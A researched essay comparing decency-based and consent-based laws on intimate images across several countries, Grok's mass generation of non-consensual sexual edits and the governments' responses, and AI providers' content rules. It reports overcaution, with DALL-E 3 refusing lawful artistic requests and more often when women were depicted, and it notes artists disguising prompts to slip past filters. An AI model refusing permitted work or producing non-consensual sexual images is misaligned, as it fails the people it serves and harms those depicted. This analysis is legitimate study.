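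Four non-profit organisations told Chibelushi that victims face punishment. A woman using the name Stella went to the police after a leak and ended up in custody. Her case was still before the courts when Chibelushi wrote. The singers Nandy and Bill Nass were arrested after an intimate clip of them went viral, though both said someone had stolen it. WiLDAF Tanzania, a women's rights organisation, gave legal aid to ten people in this position in 2021.

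The head of the police cybercrime unit, Joshua Mwangaza, denied all of this. He said that the offender is the person who published the picture and that the law is "very clear". His reading is the more natural one, and a court could adopt it without changing the statute. There are no official figures on whether his officers follow it. If they don't, the fault in Tanzania lies as much with the police as with the law.

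### In re S.K.

A Maryland case shows that American law can work this way too, at least when the person shown is under 18. S.K., a 16-year-old girl, and her two best friends tried to outdo each other by exchanging silly pictures and videos. She sent them a sexual video of herself, which spread around their school after the friends fell out. When the school's police officer spoke to her, she cried and thought he had come to stop it spreading, but he referred her to prosecutors.

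Maryland prosecutors charged a teenage girl in juvenile court over a sexual video of herself that she had shared. The charges were making child pornography, distributing it, and displaying an obscene item to a minor. The judge dismissed the first count, upheld the other two and put her on supervised probation. In 2019 Maryland's highest court upheld both findings. The sex was legal, because the age of consent in Maryland is 16. But the child pornography statute forbade any "person" to distribute such a video, and the court held that this included the minor shown in it. The judges acknowledged that there might be good reasons to treat teenage sexting differently and left the matter to the legislature. A dissenting judge thought that a law meant to protect children from exploitation should not apply to a girl whom nobody else had exploited.

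Only the obscenity count was a morality-based offence in the usual sense. The case is more troubling because the other count came from a law that almost everyone supports. That law treats a child as unable to consent to such a picture, yet Maryland held this child responsible for distributing it. Many other American states have passed separate, milder rules for teenagers.

### Does fear of prosecution stop victims from reporting?

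Lawyers and campaigners in several of these countries think such cases deter other women from coming forward. Indonesia at Melbourne predicted that Nuril's conviction would dissuade other women from seeking redress. Lindsey Kukunda, who runs a Ugandan website for women facing online harassment, advises women never to go to a police station alone. Newspapers covered Heard's arrest widely, so it probably had some effect on women with similar pictures.

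Still, the evidence is thin. It consists mostly of predictions, interviews and the experience of support organisations, which meet the women who did ask for help. None of these accounts compares reporting rates with and without a risk of prosecution. WiLDAF's ten clients show that some people needed a lawyer, but we can't tell from their cases how many others never sought help.

General crime figures don't show much about whether women with leaked pictures report the leaks. Fardy and Kaprisma cite Indonesia's national commission on violence against women, which recorded 406,178 cases in 2018, up from 348,466 the year before, even though the Supreme Court convicted Nuril that September. But 392,610 of the 2018 cases came from the records of religious courts, which mainly handle family disputes such as divorce, so the total could easily rise while women with leaked pictures kept quiet.

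Victims also have other reasons to avoid the police, which repealing a decency law would not remove. Zakia Msangi, a lawyer at WiLDAF, says that women fear bringing shame on their families. Another Tanzanian woman, Mwanaisha, said that officers wanted money before they would investigate. In Uganda, the head of the police cybercrime unit told CIPESA that ordinary stations lack the means to handle such cases and that blackmailers are hard to trace because they use stolen phones.

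Uganda's 2021 ruling could help researchers measure how much the Anti-Pornography Act discouraged women from going to the police. If fear of the Act kept many women from reporting leaked pictures, complaints should have risen more in Uganda than in neighbouring countries after August 2021. The comparison would need better police records than Uganda seems to have, and many women may not have heard of the ruling.

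### Abusers convicted under decency laws

Decency laws have also helped put abusers in prison. In 2018 a court in West Bengal, India, sentenced Animesh Boxi to five years for posting intimate material of a woman on a pornographic website after she ended their relationship. The judge convicted him of obscenity under sections 67 and 67A of the Information Technology Act, and also of several offences against the woman herself, including stalking and violating her privacy.

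Indonesian prosecutors have relied more heavily on Article 27(1). Indonesia at Melbourne cites court decisions from Sleman and Makassar in cases of this type and calls them uncontroversial. In a widely reported case in July 2023, a court in Pandeglang, on Java, convicted Alwi Husen Maolana under the same article as Nuril and sentenced him to six years for spreading a sexual video of a student.

Supporters of decency laws can reasonably blame officials rather than the laws when a victim is taken to court. Bigirwa, a severe critic of Uganda's Act, partly agrees. Before the ruling, she argued that the government should amend the Act and also interpret it in a way that holds perpetrators accountable. An obscenity law could also exempt anyone shown in a picture that somebody else released, and otherwise stay the same.

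But discretion is an unreliable protection, because the statutes give officials no reason to distinguish the person who leaks an image from the person in it. Ophelia Kemigisha, a Ugandan human rights lawyer, told GenderIT, a feminist technology website, that the Act was a blanket ban that did not recognise leaked images as violence, which is why victims were arrested for "broadcasting". A prosecutor who believes that intimate pictures corrupt society will see two offenders, when only one would be guilty under a consent-based law. Lawmakers who wanted to exempt the woman would have to take their reason from a different kind of law, such as one based on consent.

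### Indonesia's sexual violence law

Indonesia's Law 12/2022 on sexual violence crimes makes it an offence to make a recording, picture or screenshot with sexual content without the consent of the person in it. It also punishes sending sexual material to someone who does not want it. Article 14 exempts anyone who does these things in the public interest or to defend themselves against sexual violence, which closely fits Nuril's recording. Article 69 promises victims protection from criminal charges and civil suits over the sexual violence they have reported.

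The new law is an improvement, but its protection has gaps. The offence concerns making a recording without consent, so it does not clearly cover a man who publishes a video that his girlfriend agreed to make. Prosecutors in Pandeglang charged Maolana under Article 27(1), although the sexual violence law had been in force since May 2022. As long as prosecutors need decency law to punish men who publish such videos, they can also use it against the women who appear in them.

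The exemption in Article 14 applies to offences under that article and does not expressly cancel others. Article 8 of the Pornography Law still makes it a crime to appear in pornography by consent. The new Criminal Code's definition of pornography includes sound and conversation as well as pictures, so officials could still treat a recording like Nuril's as pornography under Article 407. A court might well hold that Article 69 protects a woman who has reported the abuse. The article would give less protection to a woman who was denounced before she went to the police, and the women most afraid of prosecution are the least likely to report first.

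### Victims of sexual deepfakes

In principle, a woman in a sexual deepfake should be safe from all these charges, because she took no part in making or sending it. No prosecution of a woman over an AI deepfake of herself is widely known, and in the deepfake cases that are widely known, the police pursued the maker. In July 2025 police in Assam, India, arrested an engineer who had used a former girlfriend's photograph to invent "Babydoll Archi", an Instagram star with more than a million followers. The accusations included distributing obscene material, sexual harassment, forgery and defamation. The woman was not on social media and learned of the account only when it went viral. Her family complained, and the police treated her as the victim from the start.

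Akol's experience in Uganda is a reason not to rely on that. She told the police in 2018 that her picture was a fabrication, but the committee's chair kept speaking as if she had posed for it. If her account is true, her ex-boyfriend needed some Photoshop skill to make the picture. Now anyone with a portrait of a woman can make one using an image model. A woman who has to prove that she never took such a photograph has no original to show.

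## What happened when Grok's sexual images reached many legal systems at once?

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) explains that users needed only a picture and a few words, and that some of the resulting images sexualised children. Grok worked inside X, so the images could spread on the same platform where people made them. Within a month, governments with very different laws on sexual images were responding to the same product and publicly giving their reasons.

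### The pictures and the first blocks

Estimates of the scale differ in what they count. Arab News' *Indonesia threatens to ban Musk’s Grok AI over degrading images* reports an analysis of 20,000 pictures that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and that 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, put the total at three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). These figures don't measure how many of the people pictured had agreed. A smaller count by Reuters comes closer to measuring that. In ten minutes on 2 January, it found 102 attempts to edit photographs so that young women and children appeared in bikinis, according to Ashri's (2026) Kompas article, *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm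 ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*.

Musk answered that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On this view, the user is responsible and the law sets the limit. X then restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers, but critics said this did not fully address the problem (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). A subscription helps a company identify its user, but it doesn't show whether the woman in the photograph consented.

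Indonesia's communications ministry warned on 7 January that it might block Grok and X. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. The block was patchy, and two days later Kompas could still chat with Grok, although only paying users could make or edit pictures without restrictions.

Malaysia followed on 11 January. Its communications regulator, the MCMC, had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards. According to The Star's *No Grok for now, says MCMC* (2026), X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad pictures, and the regulator objected that this ignored risks in the tool's design. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

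Britain, the European Union and India put pressure on X without blocking Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to make it a crime for companies to supply tools that create nude images without consent. Musk called the British government "fascist". The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. India's government wrote to X's representatives about pictures of women.

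### How access returned and where the investigations stand

Malaysia restored access on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that X had confirmed the required safeguards were in place. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that the regulator had also appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings, but did not specify what these would involve.

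Indonesia began restoring access to Grok around 1 February, after X sent the minister a letter of commitments. X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, stricter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents, according to *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, from the state news agency ANTARA. The ministry said it would keep checking and block Grok again if it found violations. As reported, the commitments don't specify which pictures Grok must refuse.

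The British investigation has been slower, partly because of a gap in the law. On 3 February Ofcom announced that it was not investigating xAI. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act limits Ofcom's power to investigate images that standalone chatbots create, so Ofcom is examining how X handled the risk of deepfakes spreading on its network. Britain's privacy regulator opened a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

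Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation, records that Ofcom also planned to test Grok in February and March with its own accounts and devices. In October the investigation reached the stage at which Ofcom decides whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The newspaper also cites a Reuters report of findings that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people, even when users said those people had not consented.

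Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, months after xAI had announced technical limits on Grok's images, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's own website. This is a reason to doubt that a company's written promise is enough to stop such images. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock-market listing.

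The European investigation still had no outcome in early December, when the EU's ban on nudification apps took effect. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them, and that it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She doubts that a new ban will help much if the Commission doesn't enforce the rules it already has.

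### The reasons each government gave

Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, justified blocking Grok by calling non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, dignity and citizens' security. Although Indonesia has strict decency laws, she did not give stopping pornography as the reason. Ashri quotes her statement in Indonesian, and it contains the same three grounds, so they were not added in translation for foreign readers.

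Other Indonesian officials mixed the two kinds of reason. On 7 January Alexander Sabar, a senior official in the ministry, spoke of privacy and a right to one's own image. The ministry considered the edits more than a moral concern because the people in them lose control over their visual identity. But Sabar also cited Article 407 of the new Criminal Code and Article 172, which defines pornography by whether it violates moral norms (ANTARA, 2026). Two days later the police warned about photographs used without their owners' consent and described the crime as manipulating photos with "obscene or immoral content" (Indonesian National Police, *Police to Act against Grok for Abuse in Sexual Content*, 2026). Syamsu Rizal, a member of parliament, wanted Grok blocked partly because careless use of AI would damage "the nation's morals" (VOI, *Commission I of the DPR encourages Komdigi to block Grok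 AI*).

The ministry did not have to choose between these reasons, because it based the block on a 2020 regulation that forbids online services to carry or facilitate prohibited content, regardless of why it is prohibited.

Malaysia's regulator objected on grounds of both decency and consent. Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, reports that it objected to "obscene, sexually explicit, indecent, grossly offensive, and non-consensual manipulated images". The law it cited, section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, covers obscene, indecent and grossly offensive communications but does not mention consent, so the regulator added that objection itself.

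| Government | Reasons about the person shown | Reasons about decency or viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Human rights, dignity, privacy, control over one's own image | Pornography that violates moral norms |
| Malaysia | Non-consensual images, including of women and minors | Obscene, indecent and grossly offensive images |
| Philippines | Sexual abuse and exploitation of children | None reported |
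| United Kingdom | Intimate image abuse, child sexual abuse material | Pornography that children can view |
| European Union | Illegal sexual images, gender-based violence, harm to well-being | None |
| India | Misuse of pictures of women | "Vulgar" and "indecent" images |

The entry for India is the weakest because it rests on Ashri's one-sentence paraphrase of the letter. The British entry comes from Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, whose concern about pornography is limited to children and so implies no objection to adults viewing it. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists gender-based violence among the risks. This is closer to MacKinnon and Dworkin's argument about equality than to Benn's argument about one woman's consent.

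Indonesia and Malaysia gave reasons based on both decency and consent, so the statements don't fit a simple division between countries that care about one and countries that care about the other. However, ministers may have emphasised human rights because a foreign company would find that harder to dismiss.

### What X's geoblocking left available

In January, X announced limits on edits that put real people into revealing clothing. Blum-Dumontet reports that these limits applied only where such edits were illegal.

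This approach appeals to a company that wants to stay out of moral disputes, because the company can obey Indonesia's decency laws and Britain's consent-based laws without imposing either on the rest of the world. But it is not neutral where the law permits an edit. X had to choose there, and it put the user who wanted the picture ahead of the person who had not agreed to it.

The choice affected many people, because many countries have no law on non-consensual images and some existing laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, don't cover images of someone in a bikini. A rule that follows the law closely will therefore permit many of the edits that caused the outrage.

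Geoblocking also depends on where the user is, although the harm falls on the person in the picture. After the British MP Jess Asato condemned Grok in January, users generated a fake picture of her in a bikini and a video of her being drugged before a sexual assault. A geoblock in Britain can stop only users there from making such a picture. Someone in a country where the edit is legal can still make one, and people in Britain may see it unless X removes or hides it.

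### Agreeing on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how a free society can be stable when its citizens follow different religions and moral philosophies. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own beliefs. A Christian might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, while a follower of Mill might support it because people should choose how to live. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only as long as it lacks the power to win. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power because each side believes the principles are right.

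Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, described a more modest kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People who can't agree on a general theory can often agree about a particular case. They may all want to protect an endangered species, one because nature has value in itself and another because the species might yield a medicine. Rawls looked for agreement on abstract principles, but Sunstein thought people often reach it by being more specific. However, people who have agreed only on one case may have no shared way to decide the next.

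The reaction to Grok mostly fits Sunstein's description. Governments condemned image 2, the sexual deepfake of a real adult who did not consent, without first deciding what they thought of pornography. An official who believes that explicit pictures corrupt society and one who cares only about consent could both demand that Grok stop making such images.

But their agreement may look wider than it was, because some of the pictures showed children, and both kinds of law forbid sexual images of children. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, the Philippines treated Grok's undressing feature as a form of online sexual abuse and exploitation of children. That is weak evidence of agreement about image 2. Statements that also cover adults are better evidence, such as Indonesia's on the right to one's own image and Britain's on intimate image abuse.

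Hafid's statement suggests that some governments may agree on a principle as well as a verdict. If Indonesian officials believe that making a sexual picture of someone without her consent violates her dignity, they agree with British officials about why image 2 is wrong. This would be closer to an overlapping consensus, although Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a single society, not regulators in several.

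How much force the principle has in Indonesia depends on what happens when it conflicts with decency law. Article 8 of the Pornography Law, for instance, can still make a woman a criminal when someone else releases her private video. Indonesian law protects consent most reliably when decency law supports the same outcome, as it does for image 2.

X's geoblocking is closer to a modus vivendi. X adjusted its product to each country's laws, and nothing in that policy would lead X to keep a limit if a government repealed the law behind it.

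### Where the agreement would break

Suppose a woman asks Grok for an explicit picture of herself and gets what she wanted (image 1). Hafid's objection to non-consensual deepfakes does not apply, but Article 407 still punishes a provider that supplies pornography. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) notes that Indonesian authorities have used the Pornography Law to charge people who sell explicit pictures of themselves on the website OnlyFans. British law generally does not punish consenting adults for this.

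Ofcom's investigation shows that a regulator can treat pornography very differently when consent is not the issue. Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornographic content on X. After X changed its systems to block this material for under-18s and unverified users, Ofcom dropped the issue from its main investigation, although it is still monitoring the age checks. An age check would not satisfy Indonesian law, because Article 407 also forbids providing pornography to adults. When Indonesia restored access, Sabar wanted to curb "illegal and explicit content" and demanded full compliance with Indonesian regulations. Taken literally, that includes explicit pictures even when everyone shown in them consented.

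The governments would also disagree about image 4, the explicit picture of an invented adult. Grok's image generator has a "spicy mode" for adult content, and X could offer such pictures to adults in Britain behind an age check. Article 407 would still apply to them in Indonesia. Malaysia's regulator described the images it objected to in five ways, and only "non-consensual" would no longer apply if the woman in them were invented.

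## What rules do AI companies apply now, and whose values shaped them?

A provider has to decide how explicit sexual images of adults may be and what users may do with a real person's likeness. The written rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all forbid sexual deepfakes. The companies differ more on explicitness, because xAI allows some nudity that the other four generally refuse.

### The written rules of five providers

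| Provider and documents | Explicit material showing adults | Likeness of real people | Main basis | Varies by country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Model Spec and usage policies (October 2025) | No erotica, except in artistic, scientific and similar contexts | No intimate content without consent; no deceptive realistic likeness without consent | Commercial risk and protection of minors for explicitness; consent for likeness | Yes, where local law requires |
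| Anthropic: usage policy (September 2025) | Banned | Sexual deepfakes fall under the general ban | Works like a decency rule | One rule for all users |
| Google: generative AI prohibited use policy (December 2024) | No content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with exceptions such as art | No non-consensual intimate images | Decency for explicitness; consent for likeness | One rule for all users |
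| Meta: Community Standards (as of 2025) | Most nudity and sexual activity banned | No non-consensual intimate images | Decency for explicitness; consent for likeness | One rule, plus local legal restrictions |
| xAI: acceptable use policy (January 2025) and announcements of January 2026 | Some nudity of invented adults allowed | No pornographic depictions of real people | Law and American film ratings | Yes |

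Most of the rules on explicitness work like morality-based laws. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, much as the *Miller* test protects works of serious value. Anthropic bans sex acts, fetish content and erotic chat even if everyone involved is invented. Because its models mainly produce text, the ban affects stories more than pictures. Neither company's rule on explicitness depends on consent, so both exclude image 1, the explicit picture of an adult who agreed, and image 4, the explicit picture of an invented adult.

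xAI comes closest to permitting image 4. In January 2026 Musk wrote that Grok, with its adult setting switched on, should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, as R-rated films do. He called this "the de facto standard in America" and said it would vary elsewhere with national law. R ratings come from a board of American parents run by the film industry's trade association. So even the most permissive of the five companies starts from one country's idea of decency, and Musk mentioned only the law as a reason to depart from it.

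Rules on using a real person's likeness are more often based on consent. OpenAI's usage policies forbid using someone's photorealistic likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether it is authentic. That could cover a fabricated version of image 3, such as a realistic picture of a woman without her headscarf, which few laws would forbid. xAI's policy bans pornographic depictions of real people even if they consented. The company adopted it a year before Grok's users began digitally undressing women on a large scale, so the written ban evidently did little by itself. Pictures of women in bikinis may not have counted as pornographic under the policy.

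Meta used to forbid "derogatory sexualized photoshop". In 2024 its Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, considered AI-made nude pictures of two public figures, one Indian and one American. Meta had added the picture of the American to a bank of images it removes automatically, because the press had covered it. Meta found no such coverage of the picture of the Indian figure, which stayed on Instagram until the Board took up the case. The Board recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual", which is a better test because a flattering deepfake can also lack consent.

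### How the Model Spec ranks instructions

OpenAI publishes a detailed account of how its models should handle such requests. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones:

1. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by type of user, for instance by age.
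3. Developer instructions come from businesses that build products on OpenAI's models.
4. User instructions come from the person using the product.
5. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can displace. A request to talk like a realistic pirate displaces the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors is a Root rule. It covers fictional as well as real children, and OpenAI says this is the only content it prohibits in all circumstances.

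The rule against erotica is one level lower, at System, and covers text, audio and images, with exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts. Developers and users can't override it, but OpenAI can. The company wrote that it was exploring a "grown-up mode" while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. OpenAI therefore treats explicit content as something it may allow for adults, but lack of consent as a reason to refuse.

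Compliance with local law is also a System rule. If OpenAI allowed erotica for adults, its models would still have to refuse it in countries that forbid it. But a user in Jakarta would then get a more informative refusal, because the model must disclose what type of material it left out for legal reasons, and why. The duty to obey local law is subject to OpenAI's "red-line principles", which include never facilitating persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI does not say whether a decency law could conflict with them.

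The Spec does less to establish consent. Models may translate, summarise or otherwise transform sensitive material that a user supplies, and they should assume that the user has permission to supply it because, OpenAI says, a model often lacks the context to judge. This exception does not allow a model to add new sexual content, so it would not let a user undress the person in a portrait. That limit does not protect a woman whose ex-partner uploads intimate material that she sent him in confidence. For such cases, OpenAI relies on other measures, such as monitoring accounts and responding to reports.

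OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, has since announced a new version of the document organised around five values, including minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Outsiders can check a rule more easily, but a model with good judgement might cope better with image 3, which is dangerous for reasons that a short rule is unlikely to capture.

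### Who writes OpenAI's rules

The Spec is mostly the work of OpenAI's staff. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the result. Lawyers and communications staff take part alongside researchers. OpenAI also gathers public feedback, including through a survey, but its staff make the final decision.

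One of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. Commercial risk is therefore an official reason for its rules, alongside preventing serious harm and serving users. This gives more weight to those who can damage the company, such as a regulator or a large customer, than to people who usually can't, such as a woman in Pakistan whose picture someone has altered.

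OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to follow by judging what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also accepts that there is often no moral answer everyone can agree on. But OpenAI has to take a position on erotica, because refusing to produce it overrides adults who want it, and producing it rejects the view of people like George that it harms the whole community.

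### ChatGPT's adult mode

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom" and promised to avoid arbitrary restrictions. However, a summary in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows that the rule against erotica remained at the level then called Platform, where only OpenAI could change it.

OpenAI went further that October with a plan to loosen the restrictions, which Wilkins described in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle of treating adult users like adults. After criticism, he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to the boundaries society sets for R-rated films, the same American standard that Musk used three months later.

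Altman's remark is a reasonable defence of image 4, which shows no real person. It would not justify image 2, the sexual deepfake, but Altman did not suggest it would, and OpenAI kept its ban on deepfakes.

OpenAI did not launch the feature in December. It then aimed for the first quarter of 2026, but in March it shelved the feature with no new date. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* linked the decision to a wider shift away from risky consumer products and towards business tools. In the same week, OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT.

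OpenAI also had technical problems. Axios cites a Financial Times report that the company had trouble removing references to bestiality and incest during testing. The Wall Street Journal reported that its age-prediction system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by then, so a similar error rate could have exposed very many children to erotica.

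Outside experts gave Axios further explanations. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania saw "simply a pure business decision" at a time when a company would not want to unsettle investors. These explanations are compatible, since public pressure over child safety is also a business risk.

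The reported reasons did not include a judgment by OpenAI that erotica is wrong for adults. The Journal also reported that the first version would have been limited to text, so it would not have settled what image models may generate. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica still applied.

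### Investors and employees

Investors' influence is difficult to isolate because they rarely need to make public demands. OpenAI had recently announced $110 billion in new investment and, in Axios's view, was preparing for a stock-market listing. Managers in that position may drop a controversial feature before any investor complains. The Financial Times did report concern about sexualised AI among investors and staff, which makes adult mode the best-documented case of investor influence, but there were several other pressures against it.

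Individual employees seem to have less power. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a policy executive who had opposed adult mode. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. The company shelved the feature the following month, but it is unclear how much staff objections contributed.

### App stores and payment networks

Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material" from its App Store and defines it partly by whether it is meant to be erotic rather than aesthetic. This is a decency rule, and it applies even in countries where pornography is legal. A provider can still offer explicit images through a website, but it risks losing its iPhone app if it offers them in the app.

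In November 2018 Apple removed the blogging app Tumblr from its App Store after child sexual abuse material got past Tumblr's filters. The next month Tumblr banned almost all explicit images, including lawful pictures of consenting adults. Tumblr also gave other reasons for the ban, so the app's removal may not have been the only cause. But Matt Mullenweg, whose company later bought Tumblr, wrote in 2022 that app stores and card companies made it impractical to return to the old policy.

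App stores don't always use this power. In January 2026 three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok because of the undressing scandal, but both apps stayed available.

Payment networks can affect websites as well as apps. Mastercard's rules forbid merchants to sell an image that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". This wording closely resembles the *Miller* test, but Mastercard, not a jury, decides what meets it, in every country where merchants take its cards. Since 2021 Mastercard has also required sites that sell adult content to document the age, identity and consent of everyone shown. It therefore enforces both a decency rule and a consent rule, and the consent rule protects people even in countries with no law on non-consensual images.

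Civitai, a website where people share AI image models and pictures, shows how this pressure affects AI. In May 2025 its card processor stopped handling its payments. Civitai said this was because the processor objected to explicit AI content, even when it was legal and moderated. That month Civitai also banned models and pictures depicting real people, citing new laws such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The ban addressed image 2, but the processor's objection extended further, to image 4.

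It can be hard to find out who made such a decision. In July 2025, after an Australian campaign group lobbied payment companies, the game store Steam removed some sexual games and its smaller rival itch.io hid all its adult games from search. Mastercard denied requiring any restrictions on lawful games. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that payment processors and banks had passed on Mastercard's rule about offensive images. An artist who loses income this way has no court to appeal to and may not know which company to ask.

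### Meta's withdrawn Instagram feature

Meta launched an image model called Muse Image on 7 July 2026 and faced a dispute that was more about the use of people's likenesses than about explicit content. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) describes a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture. The feature was on by default, so people with public accounts had to opt out if they did not want strangers to use their faces, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026).

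Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July but kept the image model. Critics of the feature included privacy advocates, celebrities' representatives, and a Hollywood union. Cyprus Mail's *Meta pulls new AI image tool following widespread privacy backlash* (2026) quotes Meta as saying it had wanted to give people "control over whether their public content could be referenced" but that the feature had "missed the mark".

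Reports conflict over whether Meta would have told people that someone had used their pictures. Axios and the Identity Theft Resource Center reported that it would not, while Android Authority reported that Meta had promised to notify creators. A notification would have helped people complain, but it would not have given them a choice before a stranger used their pictures.

Meta's idea of control falls short of the "affirmative" consent that the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires for intimate images, because a person who never opens a settings menu has not authorised anything. Benn's reply about terms and conditions applies here too. OpenAI had chosen the opposite default in Sora, where living people had to record themselves and decide who could use their likeness.

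Even with a perfect nudity filter, Meta's Muse Image feature could have been dangerous, because a user might have needed only a woman's Instagram name to make the kind of non-explicit picture that endangered some of the people Chayn interviewed. Meta withdrew the feature within three days of launch in response to criticism, not a ruling, though according to The Decoder's *Meta kills Muse Image feature that let anyone generate AI photos*, it would probably not have survived in Europe anyway. People whose faces have commercial value and who have a union to defend them helped bring about the withdrawal, which also protects women who have neither advantage.

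### Filters and queer artists

Rules against explicit content also affect people who want to make lawful images. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 queer artists in the United States free access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and image model DALL-E 3. The artists used the models over five weeks in early 2024 and discussed their experiences in online workshops. The researchers recorded each request and whether DALL-E 3 refused it.

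The artists found that the models avoided bodies and sex. One asked DALL-E 3 for a sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau, whose sphinx has a woman's breasts, and it rejected the first two attempts. Another asked GPT-4 for homoerotic poetry and got what he called the work of "the most closeted poet I've ever read". When he asked for something more explicit, the model refused. He also asked DALL-E 3 for "intimacy" 24 times. It refused five times, and none of the pictures it made showed a same-sex couple.

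That last result has two possible causes. A filter may have blocked some images of same-sex couples, but the model may also have learned to associate intimacy with a man and a woman. Loosening the filter would not correct that association.

DALL-E 3 refused 401 of the artists' 2,092 requests, or 19%. A statistical model linked refusal to words such as "erotic", "fetish", "kink" and "body". "Female" was among the words most associated with refusal, and "male" was among those most associated with acceptance. One artist similarly complained that she met more resistance whenever she tried to include women. A filter that treats women's bodies as more sexual than men's can make women harder to depict even in nonsexual pictures.

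The filters were also inconsistent. DALL-E 3 sometimes refused a request it had accepted moments earlier, so the artists tried again. Others disguised their requests, for example by asking for two loaves of bread in the style of Tom of Finland, an artist known for homoerotic drawings. A determined user can exploit the same weaknesses to make a sexual deepfake, but the filters still stop artists who give up after the first refusal.

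Many of the artists were deliberately trying to break the models, and one person sent about a third of the image requests, so the 19% figure doesn't measure how often these systems refuse ordinary users. Taylor and colleagues kept repeated requests in their analysis, so a few persistent attempts could affect which words appear to cause refusals. They warn that the analysis is not a full audit. The artists reached the models through Microsoft's cloud service, which applies its own filters, so OpenAI may not have caused every refusal. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

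The sample was small and, as far as the researchers know, entirely urban. Everyone in it spoke English and lived in the United States, because the university's ethics board did not allow recruitment abroad. The study therefore can't show what queer artists in Indonesia or Uganda would want. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much worse the filters treated queer artists than other artists who work with the nude.

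Taylor and colleagues want AI researchers to focus on consent instead of a broad idea of "safety". They suggest letting users opt in to weaker filters, as some search engines do, while policy targets harms such as non-consensual intimate images. An opt-in records only the viewer's consent. That would be enough for image 4 and the sphinx, but a provider would still need the consent of any real person in the picture.

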